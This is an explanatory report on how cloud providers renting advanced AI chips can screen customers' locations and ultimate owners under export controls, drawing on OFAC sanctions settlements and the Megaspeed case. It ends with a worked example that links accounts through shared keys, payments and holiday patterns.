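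Providers should therefore treat a VPN on an ordinary account as one warning sign, and question the user only when something else is also wrong. They might ask the user to connect once without the VPN or to confirm their identity. Anthropic asks for identity confirmation when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. A user who fears surveillance should be able to choose the identity check, since connecting without the VPN could be dangerous.

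A provider may have only 20 tenants with several hundred advanced chips each, so it can screen them more strictly with little extra work. It can ask each tenant to register its company VPN's addresses and refuse administrators who connect from anywhere else. The provider would then notice the first time an administrator tried to connect through a consumer VPN or a stranger's home internet connection. It should also require the company VPN's login records, because an engineer in Shenzhen can use that VPN too.

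## What sanctions cases have penalised in location screening

The remote access rule is only weeks old, so providers can't yet look to penalties under it to see how carefully they must check their customers. Most public penalties for poor location screening come from sanctions law. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has settled a series of cases with companies that let people in Iran, Cuba, Syria or Crimea use an online service. Its release on each case describes what the company knew, what went wrong and how OFAC calculated the settlement. Most of these companies handled cryptocurrency, gift cards or share trading. SAP, which sells business software over the internet, is the closest to a cloud provider.

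OFAC calls the violations "apparent" because the companies settled and no court ruled on the facts. It generally accepted an IP address in a sanctioned place as enough to show that the customer was there. Some of those locations may have been wrong, and customers who hid their location with a VPN are probably missing from the counts.

### How OFAC calculates a penalty

Civil liability for sanctions violations is generally strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was serving someone in Iran. The company's knowledge mainly affects how much it pays. OFAC starts from a base amount that depends on whether the company reported the violations before the government found them and whether the case was "egregious", OFAC's term for serious cases, which usually involve wilful or reckless conduct.

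| | Company disclosed voluntarily | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of each transaction, up to a cap | An amount from a schedule, starting at $1,000 per violation |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors, such as ignored warnings or a repaired screening system. In September 2026 it moved its penalty rules into a new part 505 of its regulations. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new part records OFAC's existing practice.

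### Gaps that companies left open

BitGo, a California company that manages digital wallets for cryptocurrency, logged its users' IP addresses for account security but did not use them to screen for sanctions. Until April 2018, customers could open an account with just a name and an email address. After that, BitGo relied mostly on customers to state their country. OFAC (2020) counted 183 transactions between 2015 and 2019 for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria. The transactions totalled $9,127.79, and BitGo paid $98,830, nearly eleven times as much. By then it had hired a chief compliance officer, started blocking IP addresses from sanctioned places and checked all its existing users against OFAC's list of sanctioned people and companies.

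ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange run from Denver, had no sanctions compliance programme from 2016 to 2018. It held at least some IP addresses, which it conceded were the only indication of location it collected. According to OFAC (2025), the company made 17,183 exchanges worth $12.6 million with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, and began screening only after receiving a subpoena. The base penalty was $39.5 million, but OFAC settled for $750,000, largely because ShapeShift had closed and had little money left.

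SAP, a German software company, had far more warning. Its internal auditors found in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that it did not screen the IP addresses of customers who downloaded its software, so it could not tell which country the software was going to. The 2010 findings reached the executive board. The American company that delivered SAP's downloads had been able to screen by location for years, but SAP did not introduce this screening until 2015.

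OFAC (2021) found 190 apparent violations by SAP between 2013 and 2018, worth about $3.7 million. Most involved resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia, who sold SAP's software to companies that passed it on to users in Iran. Some SAP managers knew about these sales, and some resellers advertised their Iranian business ties on their websites. Whistleblowers also told SAP that it was selling to Iranian front companies in three countries, including Malaysia, but SAP did not adequately investigate.

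Eight of the violations were sales of cloud subscriptions to customers outside Iran who gave access to employees or others inside it. SAP had bought several American cloud businesses from 2011 onwards. Some had no sanctions controls, and SAP let them run separately under an understaffed compliance team with too little authority. It did not deal properly with the problem until September 2017. OFAC treated giving someone in Iran access to cloud software as supplying a service. Under the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion, the same remote use would not by itself have been an export of software.

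SAP settled with OFAC for $2,132,174, but OFAC treated that amount as paid out of the larger penalties from BIS and the Justice Department, which had investigated the same conduct. BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021) reports that its settlement was for $3.29 million and required three compliance audits over three years. The law firm Willkie puts the combined penalties at over $8 million in *Software company reaches global resolution with DOJ, OFAC and BIS* (2021), and says SAP also had to give up $5.14 million in unlawful gains. SAP also blocked downloads from embargoed countries, dismissed five employees and hired an outside auditor to review resellers' proposed sales.

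### Location data that companies held but did not use

Tango Card, a Seattle company, sends electronic gift cards on behalf of businesses as rewards for staff or customers. It checked the businesses that paid for the cards and used geolocation to look for fraud, but it used neither check to identify recipients in sanctioned countries. In February 2021, a client found recipients whose email addresses ended in the country codes of sanctioned places, and Tango Card then searched its own records. OFAC (2022) counted 27,720 cards, worth $386,829, sent to people with email or IP addresses linked to Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea or Crimea. The company paid $116,049. It started blocking such addresses and running monthly reports to find any it had missed.

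DaVinci Payments ran a similar business with prepaid cards and did screen recipients. To redeem a card, a user had to type in an address, and the website refused addresses in sanctioned places. A user in Tehran could get past this by typing an address in Dubai, even though daVinci also had the user's IP address. OFAC (2023) found 12,391 redemptions worth $549,135. DaVinci had identified all but 13 of them from IP addresses, and it found the other 13 from email address endings when it began blocking those IP addresses. DaVinci paid $206,213 and arranged for an outside company to run regular tests.

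OFAC criticised daVinci for relying on customers' statements about themselves when daVinci had independent evidence. A chip provider makes a similar mistake if it accepts a tenant's declaration of its ultimate parent without checking it against the tenant's contracts, payments and logins.

### Checks that stopped at sign-up

The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked customers' IP addresses when they opened accounts. After that, it compared customers with the sanctions list every day but did not block transactions by location. Customers who had signed up outside Iran could therefore trade from there, even though Kraken had IP addresses showing where those trades came from. OFAC (2022) found 826 such transactions, worth about $1.68 million, between October 2015 and June 2019.

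Kraken paid $362,159 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on compliance. It introduced automatic IP blocking and hired a head of sanctions. It also bought detailed ownership reports to help apply OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which extends sanctions to companies that sanctioned persons own by half or more. Of these measures, a chip provider is most likely to need the ownership reports, though they had little to do with the 826 transactions.

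Penalties can be much larger. In October 2022, another exchange, Bittrex, settled with OFAC for $24.3 million over its failure to keep out people in sanctioned places, and the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency imposed its own fine of $29.3 million (DLA Piper, 2022).

### Incomplete lists and broken filters

Interactive Brokers, an online stockbroker with millions of customers, screened continuously, but its list of blocked addresses was incomplete. It did not add Crimea until May 2019, more than four years after the embargo began, and it left out addresses linked to Sevastopol, the peninsula's largest city, until June 2021. OFAC does not say why. One possible cause is that the international standard for region codes lists Sevastopol separately from the rest of Crimea, so a filter that blocks only Crimea's code would miss Sevastopol. A software fault also let in some users from Iran,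 Cuba and Syria.

According to OFAC (2025), more than 200 account holders made nearly 12,000 transactions from the four places over five years. The vast majority had supplied documents or details indicating that they normally lived elsewhere, but the sanctions applied to services for people who were in those places at the time, wherever they lived. The company paid $11.8 million in a settlement that also covered other failures, including transfers to sanctioned Russian banks, so the cost of the missing addresses alone is unknown. It also spent more than $10 million on fixes, including a tool that monitors for repeated attempts to connect from sanctioned places.

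The stockbroker TradeStation had two layers of location screening, and both failed. In April 2018 it released new software for its mobile app that passed customers' logins through a server in the United States. One of the two filters began checking that server's address instead of the customer's, so every mobile user appeared to be in the United States. The other filter was a firewall, which an employee switched off in June 2021 to install an update and forgot to switch back on for nearly a year.

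TradeStation had a tool that simulated logins from sanctioned countries, but its internet and cloud providers blocked the test traffic before it reached the company's own filters, so the tests did not check whether those filters worked. The company dropped the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it. Its subscription to a daily report of blocked logins had also run out, and for more than eight months nobody in the compliance department acted on the missing reports.

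TradeStation paid $1,110,661 in March 2026 over 481 trades, worth $4.4 million, by customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea (OFAC 2026). It had earned less than $2,000 from the trades. OFAC treated a 2021 warning letter to the company about earlier faults in its location screening as an aggravating factor. OFAC still counted the trades from Syria although the United States had ended its Syria sanctions programme in 2025, so a change in the law doesn't make old access records safe to delete.

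A filter can also develop a gap when dismissing one alert suppresses later ones. Bank of America had a rule that automatically suppressed any alert identical to one an analyst had already dismissed as a false alarm. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, this was one reason payments went through sanctioned banks. The case concerned name screening, but a cloud provider could create a similar gap in location screening by permanently exempting a user whose IP address once appeared in the wrong country.

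### Staff who recommended VPNs

Exodus, a Nebraska company, offers free software for holding and exchanging cryptocurrency. Its app connects users to exchanges that other companies run. In April 2018 one of those exchanges announced that it would restrict its services by country, and then began blocking Iranian IP addresses. Iranian users asked Exodus why the app had stopped working. On 16 May, Exodus's chief executive wrote that the exchange was probably complying with American sanctions, and managers and support staff thought the same.

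Support staff nevertheless told some of these users to try a VPN. One employee explained that Exodus simply passed the user's current IP address to the exchange, which would probably not recognise an Iranian user who had changed it. OFAC (2025) found that Exodus had helped people who said they were in Iran on 254 occasions between October 2017 and January 2019. On 12 of them, staff had recommended a VPN after explaining that American law or sanctions lay behind the block. OFAC treated only those 12 as egregious, and they account for most of the penalty:

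12 × $377,700 = $4,532,400

242 × $1,000 = $242,000

Fewer than 5 per cent of the violations therefore accounted for 95 per cent of the base penalty. Exodus settled for $3,103,360. Under OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*, the company pays $2,473,360 in cash and must spend the other $630,000 on compliance or pay any unspent amount. A senior executive must also report to OFAC annually for five years on how Exodus is meeting its commitments.

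OFAC objected most strongly where Exodus staff knew why the exchange had blocked a user and helped that user avoid the block. Recommending a VPN was not in itself the offence. Exodus suggested VPNs to customers everywhere for privacy and security, and the agreement notes that some Iranians needed them to get around their government's restrictions. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the case rested on customer support rather than direct dealings with sanctioned people. A provider that trains only its compliance team could have the same problem on its help desk.

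By 2026, OFAC was listing VPN detection software among the controls a company might use. But none of these releases describes a penalty just for failing to detect a location that a customer had hidden with a VPN. In most of the cases, the company either had an address that indicated a sanctioned place or had broken the filter that would have checked it.

### Whether it pays to keep logs

OFAC used BitGo's security logs to establish where customers were and cited them as proof that BitGo had reason to know those locations. It made the same criticism of Tango Card, daVinci, Kraken and ShapeShift. A manager who read only these releases might decide that keeping no logs is safest. If BitGo had discarded its users' IP addresses, OFAC would have had trouble identifying the 183 transactions.

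The calculation is less attractive once voluntary disclosure comes into it. A company without logs can't find its own violations, so it can't report them before somebody else does. BitGo did not disclose voluntarily, and the difference in its base penalty was large:

Without disclosure: 183 × $1,000 = $183,000

With disclosure: $9,127.79 ÷ 2 ≈ $4,564

The gap between the base penalty with and without disclosure widens when a company has many small transactions. Tango Card's cards were worth about $14 each, and its base penalty after disclosure was $193,414. If it had not disclosed, the base penalty would have been $27.7 million, at $1,000 a card.

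| Case | Apparent violations | Disclosed voluntarily? | Base penalty | Settlement | Share of base |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BitGo (2020) | 183 | No | $183,000 | $98,830 | 54% |
| SAP (2021) | 190 | Yes | $1,316,157 | $2,132,174 | 162% |
| Tango Card (2022) | 27,720 | Yes | $193,414 | $116,049 | 60% |
| Kraken (2022) | 826 | Yes | $840,289 | $362,159 | 43% |
| daVinci (2023) | 12,391 | Yes | $274,950 | $206,213 | 75% |
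| Interactive Brokers (2025) | 12,367 | Yes | $60,130,059 | $11,832,136 | 20% |
| ShapeShift (2025) | 17,183 | No | $39,515,000 | $750,000 | 2% |
| Exodus (2025) | 254 | No | $4,774,400 | $3,103,360 | 65% |
| TradeStation (2026) | 481 | Yes | $2,221,322 | $1,110,661 | 50% |

Fixing the failures and cooperating reduced the penalty further in most cases, including for companies that hadn't disclosed their violations. The size of the reduction is hard to predict. Tango Card and daVinci had similar businesses and similar failures, and both disclosed them, but Tango Card received a 40 per cent reduction and daVinci 25 per cent. SAP is the only company in the table that paid more than its base penalty. OFAC raised the penalty even though SAP had disclosed and cooperated, and it listed eight years of ignored audits first among the aggravating factors.

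OFAC's rules count a disclosure as voluntary only if it arrives before, or at the same time as, the government discovers the violation. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Exodus said it had submitted a voluntary disclosure, but it had also received a subpoena in 2018. The timing probably explains why OFAC gave it no credit for disclosing. A company that answers slowly can also lose credit for cooperation. Bank of America gave OFAC piecemeal answers and paid its full base penalty.

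Deleting logs also does not reliably hide users' locations, because other evidence can reveal them. Tango Card's client noticed the endings of email addresses, and the people who wrote to Exodus said they were in Iran. After the BitGo case, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) advised that collecting location data may be prudent for American services that handle financial transactions. In the daVinci and Interactive Brokers releases, OFAC advises obtaining location data as well as using it.

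Still, these cases cannot show that keeping logs is always in a company's interest, because they include only companies that came forward or that OFAC caught. If other companies kept no logs and escaped notice, they do not appear in any release. A company that thinks discovery unlikely therefore has a real incentive to avoid logging, and the best remedy is a rule that requires logs. For companies that already keep logs, the releases give a clear reason to read them.

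### Strict liability, knowledge and headquarters

Suppose an engineer in Tehran uses a residential proxy in Singapore to rent one chip from an American provider. The provider has probably violated sanctions even if nothing in its records pointed to Iran, although OFAC might decide not to penalise it. Section 744.24 would not apply to such a small rental, wherever the engineer was.

Suppose a group in Shenzhen uses a Singapore company with expertly forged ownership papers to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia. If the provider investigated properly and found no reason for doubt, it lacked the "knowledge" that the licence requirement depends on, so its mistake would not violate section 744.24. A provider that skipped the investigation would struggle to claim that protection, because the EAR define knowledge broadly.

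Sanctions law sometimes uses a similar test. SAP's liability for sales to companies outside Iran depended on whether it had "knowledge or reason to know" that they intended the software specifically for Iran. OFAC's evidence included internal messages, whistleblowers' reports, resellers' websites and IP addresses. The SAP case is the best guide to how BIS might build a case about chip rentals, since BIS would also have to show what a provider knew about someone behind its immediate customer.

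The October 2026 settlement with Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, is a closer match on ownership. Its customer was a Russian manufacturer mostly owned by a sanctioned state company (Mr. Sanctions, *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685*, 2026). Better IP screening would not have shown Extreme who owned the customer. However, the paperwork for nine orders named a different company as the end user, and Extreme missed obvious clues (Mr. Sanctions, *OFAC Penalizes Extreme Networks $1,529,685*, 2026). OFAC called the case egregious, so the base penalty was half the legal maximum even though Extreme had disclosed the violations voluntarily, and OFAC reduced it by only 10 per cent. The settlement came to about $170,000 per order, compared with about $2,300 per trade for TradeStation.

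### Lessons for chip rentals

Ignoring IP addresses made a penalty larger in the sanctions cases, but under section 744.24 ignored records could also help establish the knowledge that makes a licence necessary in the first place. A chip provider would repeat BitGo's mistake if its security staff saw where a tenant's administrators logged in from and never told the staff who check ownership.

An IP address correctly located in Iran shows that the user is there, which is the fact that matters under sanctions law. For export controls, however, an address in Shenzhen is only a clue to where a tenant is headquartered, and one such login would rarely amount to knowledge.

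A provider that checks a tenant's ownership only when signing the lease makes the equivalent of Kraken's mistake. A data centre that checks its reseller but not the reseller's customers makes one similar to Tango Card's. In the Tango Card case, OFAC said that making customers promise to comply helps but does not remove the need for other controls. BIS is likely to take the same view of indirect access.

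TradeStation's experience suggests testing the whole process, including whether it alerts a person. A cloud provider could create two test customers with the same invented Chinese parent, then assign 60 eight-chip H100 servers to one and 40 to the other without running any real work. If nobody receives a warning that the group has crossed the threshold, the running total doesn't work.

The closest equivalent to Exodus's advice would be a salesperson telling a Chinese group to rent through a new Singapore company, or split its order between two subsidiaries so that each looks small. Recommending a VPN to a German company's engineer in Shenzhen would not evade section 744.24.

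OFAC's penalty arithmetic carries over poorly. It counts each trade or gift card as a violation, so a log of user activity determines the size of the case. Under section 744.24, the relevant event is the transfer of a large block of computing power, and a thousand logins to it do not obviously make a thousand violations. The value of the deal is likely to matter more. If BIS valued a year's use of 800 H100s by the rent:

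800 × $2 × 24 × 365 ≈ $14 million

The maximum civil penalty would be twice that value, or about $28 million. OFAC also reduced some penalties because the violations were a tiny fraction of the company's business. That argument would be weak for a data centre whose one unlicensed tenant held 800 chips.

Of the remedies used in sanctions cases, blocking a country is the least suited to export controls on cloud computing. It was the obvious fix for Kraken, and an American provider still needs it for Iran and other places under broad sanctions. China is not under such sanctions, and a provider that blocked every Chinese IP address would still be serving a Shenzhen group whose engineers connect from Singapore. The provider might also lose useful evidence, since the group's staff would learn to use a relay after the first refusal. For large tenants, a provider would do better to record an unexpected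 Chinese login and have someone review the tenant's ownership that day.

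## When the location is permitted but the customer's owner is not

A data centre operator needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Shenzhen group's Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary passes every location check if its engineers work in Singapore. An American company's employee who logs in from a hotel in Shenzhen fails the same checks, although section 744.24 does not restrict that login.

| User's location | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Location check | Section 744.24 |
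|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Germany | Pass | No licence needed |
| Singapore | China | Pass | Licence needed above the threshold |
| Shenzhen | United States | Fail | No licence needed |
| Shenzhen | China | Fail | Licence needed above the threshold |

Location screening gives the wrong answer in the two middle rows. Other rules can still make the American employee's session unlawful. Downloading controlled technology to a laptop in Shenzhen may be an export, and a login from Tehran raises sanctions problems regardless of who owns the employer.

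### Subsidiaries, shells, resellers and single-customer sites

An ordinary subsidiary is the easiest case. It has staff and an office, and a large parent company usually lists it in its annual report. A provider that asks about ownership will normally get a true answer.

A group can put several shell companies, which have no staff or business of their own, between itself and the lease. For example, the customer might be a Singapore company that belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to one in Hong Kong. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and local firms supply directors for a fee. A Singaporean director on the register is therefore weak evidence of Singaporean control.

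The *Wall Street Journal* described a chain of this kind in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, first through a Singapore subsidiary and later through a new Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. If each server held eight H100s, the rental was about three times today's threshold. A location check would have correctly placed the engineers in Malaysia.

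Resellers lease data-centre capacity in bulk, divide it up and sell it on. This is a normal commercial practice, and the data centre may never learn the final customer's name. A reseller with 50 customers is a real business, but one whose single customer arrived on the same day as the chips may exist only to sign the lease on that customer's behalf.

An operator can also build a data centre around one tenant. The tenant commits to several years' rent before construction starts, the operator borrows against that commitment, and the tenant's engineers may choose the chips. The operator owns everything and may have no Chinese shareholders. The evidence about the user is then in the loan papers, because a bank will want to know who will pay the rent.

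The *Journal* reported a deal that combined several of these features in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers from Aivres, a Californian manufacturer partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese group on the Entity List. Counted as B200s, the chips come to:

2,300 × 36,000 = 82,800,000 TPP

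That is almost seven times the threshold. Renting chips to a Chinese company was not in itself a violation at the time.

Some of the intermediaries are in the United States. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, quotes a CBS News report on Californian companies that Nvidia lists as partners. One belongs to a Chinese firm whose chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. Another changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese-owned parent. According to CBS, some of these Californian companies leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

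None of this proves an unlawful sale, and a chief executive's degree is poor evidence of one. But an American address doesn't settle the legal question, because a Californian company with a Chinese ultimate parent is a Chinese customer under section 744.24. The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries excludes what Morrison Foerster calls "qualifying" companies with American headquarters, and it may be hard to tell whether a Chinese-owned Californian company is one of them. If BIS looked only at the headquarters of the company that receives the chips, a Chinese group could qualify through a Californian subsidiary.

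### The Megaspeed case

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing on Nvidia chips. The public evidence does not fully establish who controls the company or who used its machines.

Megaspeed's filings are the strongest evidence. According to *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Press reports have traced it to 7Road, a Chinese online games company. Megaspeed's sole shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The two companies' filings list only two officers, a director named Tan Yong Peng and a company secretary. Both are Singapore citizens, and the secretary has the same address as Swiftdata.

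The filings also describe very fast growth:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assets | $33 million | $3 billion |
| Revenue | None | $294 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

At two dollars per chip-hour, revenue of $294 million would pay for 147 million chip-hours, or about 16,800 chips running all year. Customers on that scale should be easy to name. The cash-flow statement lists only $844,555 of spending on investments in 2024, so Megaspeed must have acquired most of its new assets in some other way. It may have used leases, supplier credit or customers' deposits, all of which are worth tracing because whoever financed the chips may have decided who used them.

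Records of a company's officers can also mislead. Media reports say that Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023. American agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August. A provider that relied on the 2023 change would have believed she had left, though by the American account she was still running the business a year and a half later.

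*The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complex web of other companies. These links are a good reason to investigate Swiftdata's owners, but they don't make Megaspeed's present ultimate parent Chinese, because the legal test concerns the parent at the time of the transaction.

The allegations come mainly from the US government. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.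 The conspiracy charges against three people followed in December and remain unproven.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Six belong to the Megaspeed network in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny, the rule does not name a parent company for Apex. A compliance officer who found Apex on the list would need another source to learn that it was Chinese-owned.

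BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that anyone had diverted chips. Even so, suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies any item subject to the EAR, in any quantity, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

Megaspeed had responded to the suspicions on 12 November, before the listing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it told reporters that it had cooperated with American inspections, and it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics chips and review its compliance. In The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), the company says it welcomes appropriate scrutiny. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also considers the press reports unsupported by verifiable evidence.

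Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries and site visits had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. This is consistent with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, since a supplier can act on suspicion. But the statement is incomplete, because a company without Chinese shareholders can still have Chinese customers. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its reputation.

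AsiaOne mentions an allegation that Alice Huang spied for Beijing. Singapore's home affairs ministry denied that its authorities had investigated her for links to Chinese intelligence. A summary in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that Singapore police found no offence but warned her and barred her from returning.

The census of chips could help with the diversion allegation. If Megaspeed bought 10,000 chips and an auditor finds all 10,000 in its data centres, nobody has shipped them to China. But Chinese companies could still be renting every one of them. To check, the auditor would need the customer list, the allocation records and the identities of the customers' owners.

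### Finding the ultimate parent

A provider normally starts with company registers, which vary in what they reveal. Singapore companies must identify anyone who controls more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes and file the names with the government. The list isn't public, but the provider can ask the customer for a copy. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register. That makes a Chinese-owned Californian company harder to check than some of its foreign competitors.

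Checking a customer's name against lists of blacklisted companies is no substitute for researching its owners. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own at least 50 per cent. Thompson Coburn (2025) warned that the government's combined screening list would leave out those affiliates, and that ownership research takes more time and money than looking up a name. Kharon, which sells ownership data, notes that the shares of several listed owners count together towards the 50 per cent threshold, and that exporters should also consider risks below it.

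The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, so exporters need to check whether it has extended the suspension. The rule also applies a different test from section 744.24. If two listed Chinese companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a Singapore business and a Singapore fund owns the other 45 per cent, the listed companies' combined stake passes the rule's 50 per cent threshold, but the business has no obvious Chinese ultimate parent.

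"Headquarters" can be just as difficult. Many Chinese firms have moved their legal home to Singapore to reduce the risks of US-China tension, which AsiaOne calls "Singapore-washing". If the holding company, senior managers and board all move, the test in section 744.24 may no longer apply, even if the founders are Chinese and most engineers stay in Shenzhen. If only the registered address moves, BIS would have good reason to examine where the managers make decisions. The provider should therefore ask for board minutes or managers' places of work as well as a registration certificate.

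Payments help because a shell company can hide its shareholders more easily than it can pay the rent. For 300 H100s at two dollars per chip-hour, a 30-day month costs:

300 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $432,000

A company with a few thousand dollars in capital can't pay five million dollars a year from its own funds. Its bank transfers may come from a group treasury in Hong Kong, or the data centre may have asked for a guarantee before signing. The guarantor is often the parent, since few unrelated companies would promise to cover that much. Sales staff collect these guarantees to make sure the data centre gets paid, and may never show them to whoever checks ownership.

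When a data centre sells through a reseller, its contract has to pass the duty on to the reseller. The reseller should have to name its large end customers and their parents, report any change of ownership within a fixed number of days, and impose the same duties on anyone who resells again. The contract should also let the data centre contact and suspend those end customers. Without the right to suspend, an operator that later learns a customer has a Chinese parent may have to choose between breaching its contract and violating the EAR.

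A contract that requires a reseller to identify its customer depends on truthful answers. A reseller that is hiding its customer can invent a plausible substitute, complete with documents. Access records are useful then, because the people who use the chips leave traces that the reseller may not think to fake.

### Linking accounts to one another

An investigator compares accounts to see whether supposedly separate customers share people, equipment or data.

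| Shared feature | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Staff use the same office or company VPN | A shared building, mobile carrier or IT contractor |
| SSH key | The same person or team can enter both customers' servers | A contractor works for both, or a supplier installed one key everywhere |
| Working hours and holidays | The same team, or the same employer's calendar | Both have staff in the same city |
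| Code | Both have the same unpublished software | Both bought it from one supplier |
| Storage | One customer's servers save results in the other's account | A joint project |

An SSH key is stronger evidence than an address. The engineer keeps the secret half of the key and installs the public half on the server. If the same public half appears on two customers' servers, whoever holds the secret half can log in to both. A provider can compare the public halves without learning the secret half, though on bare metal it may need the customers' cooperation to see them.

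Code can also link two customers. Engineers usually pack their software into an image, a single file that each server loads when it starts. A provider that stores customers' images can compare their hashes without opening them. Matching copies of PyTorch, a free program for training AI models, don't suggest a significant connection. But if two customers have the same image and it has never been public, there is reason to ask how both got it.

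Working hours do little to distinguish a team in Shenzhen from one in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, because the three cities share a time zone, but holidays can. China stops work for about a week from 1 October, and its government usually turns a nearby weekend day into a working day to compensate. Singapore has a normal working week. A team that stops logging in on 1 October, returns a week later and also works the make-up day is probably following a Chinese calendar. The investigator should count people's logins, because training jobs run through holidays. The pattern shows only where the team works or which office sets its hours, not who owns the customer, since a German company's Shenzhen staff would leave the same one.

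Coincidences pile up quickly in a large service. With 1,000 accounts, the number of pairs to compare is:

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

If one unrelated pair in 1,000 shares some feature by chance, the search produces about 500 false links. Requiring a second feature that is just as rare cuts the expected number to 0.5 if the two features are independent. Often they aren't: two start-ups in a shared office, for example, will have the same address, similar hours and perhaps the same IT contractor.

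A provider with 20 large tenants has only 190 pairs, so a person can examine every suspicious one.

Links between accounts show that the same people operate them, but investigators need other evidence, such as a register or bank transfer, to establish who owns the customers. Once that evidence has identified one customer's parent, a strong link to a second customer's account gives investigators a reason to check whether the second customer has the same parent.

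### How Anthropic moved from location to ownership

Anthropic faced the same mismatch before BIS acted on it. Its terms of service barred use in China and other unsupported regions, but Chinese groups could still subscribe through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

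The new restriction is wider than section 744.24 in one respect, because it has no minimum amount of use. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can't buy even one subscription. The ownership test is also clearer, although it permits a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned. Because Anthropic is enforcing a contract, it can close an account on suspicion, while BIS may have to prove its case in court.

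The ownership rule gave Anthropic a reason to refuse the barred customers even if their apparent locations had been real, but Anthropic still had to find them by linking accounts to one another.

### Three customers and 900 chips

In a hypothetical Malaysian data centre, three companies registered in Singapore each rent 300 H100s. Their administrators sign in from Singapore. The operator has found that the first two have Chinese parent companies from different corporate groups, but it has no clear answer about who owns the third.

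300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP for each customer

2 × 4,749,600 = 9,499,200 TPP for the two known Chinese customers

3 × 4,749,600 = 14,248,800 TPP for all three

The investigator should work out how the rule adds customers together before spending money on investigating the third customer, because on some readings that customer's owner makes no difference. BIS's wording varies between "an entity" and "companies" and allows at least three readings.

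| Reading of the rule | Two Chinese customers | All three Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Count each customer alone | Under: 4.7 million each | Under: 4.7 million each |
| Add customers with the same ultimate parent | Under | Under, unless all three share one parent |
| Add all covered customers at the site | Under: 9.5 million | Over: 14.2 million |

BIS has not settled the point, so a cautious operator would use the last reading. Under that reading, the two known customers leave room for 157 more H100s. The third customer has 300, so whether the total exceeds the limit depends on who owns that customer.

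The register lists one shareholder, a Singapore resident who is also a director of 60 other companies. This is consistent with a paid nominee, but also with an accountant who has many small clients. The customer's accounts show $10,000 in capital and a monthly rent of $432,000. Its payments come from a Hong Kong company, and the operator's billing system shows that the second Chinese customer pays from the same account.

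The access records strengthen the connection. Both customers' servers accept the same SSH key. The third customer's administrators were absent in the first week of October but worked on the make-up Saturday. Its servers save checkpoints (partly trained versions of a model) in the second customer's storage.

A contractor could explain the shared key, and a team in China could explain the holidays. The investigator should ask for the contractor's agreement and check whether it mentions both clients. But a contractor would not normally pay its client's rent, and two unrelated companies would have little reason to keep one model's checkpoints together. The best explanation is that both sets of chips are being used for the same group.

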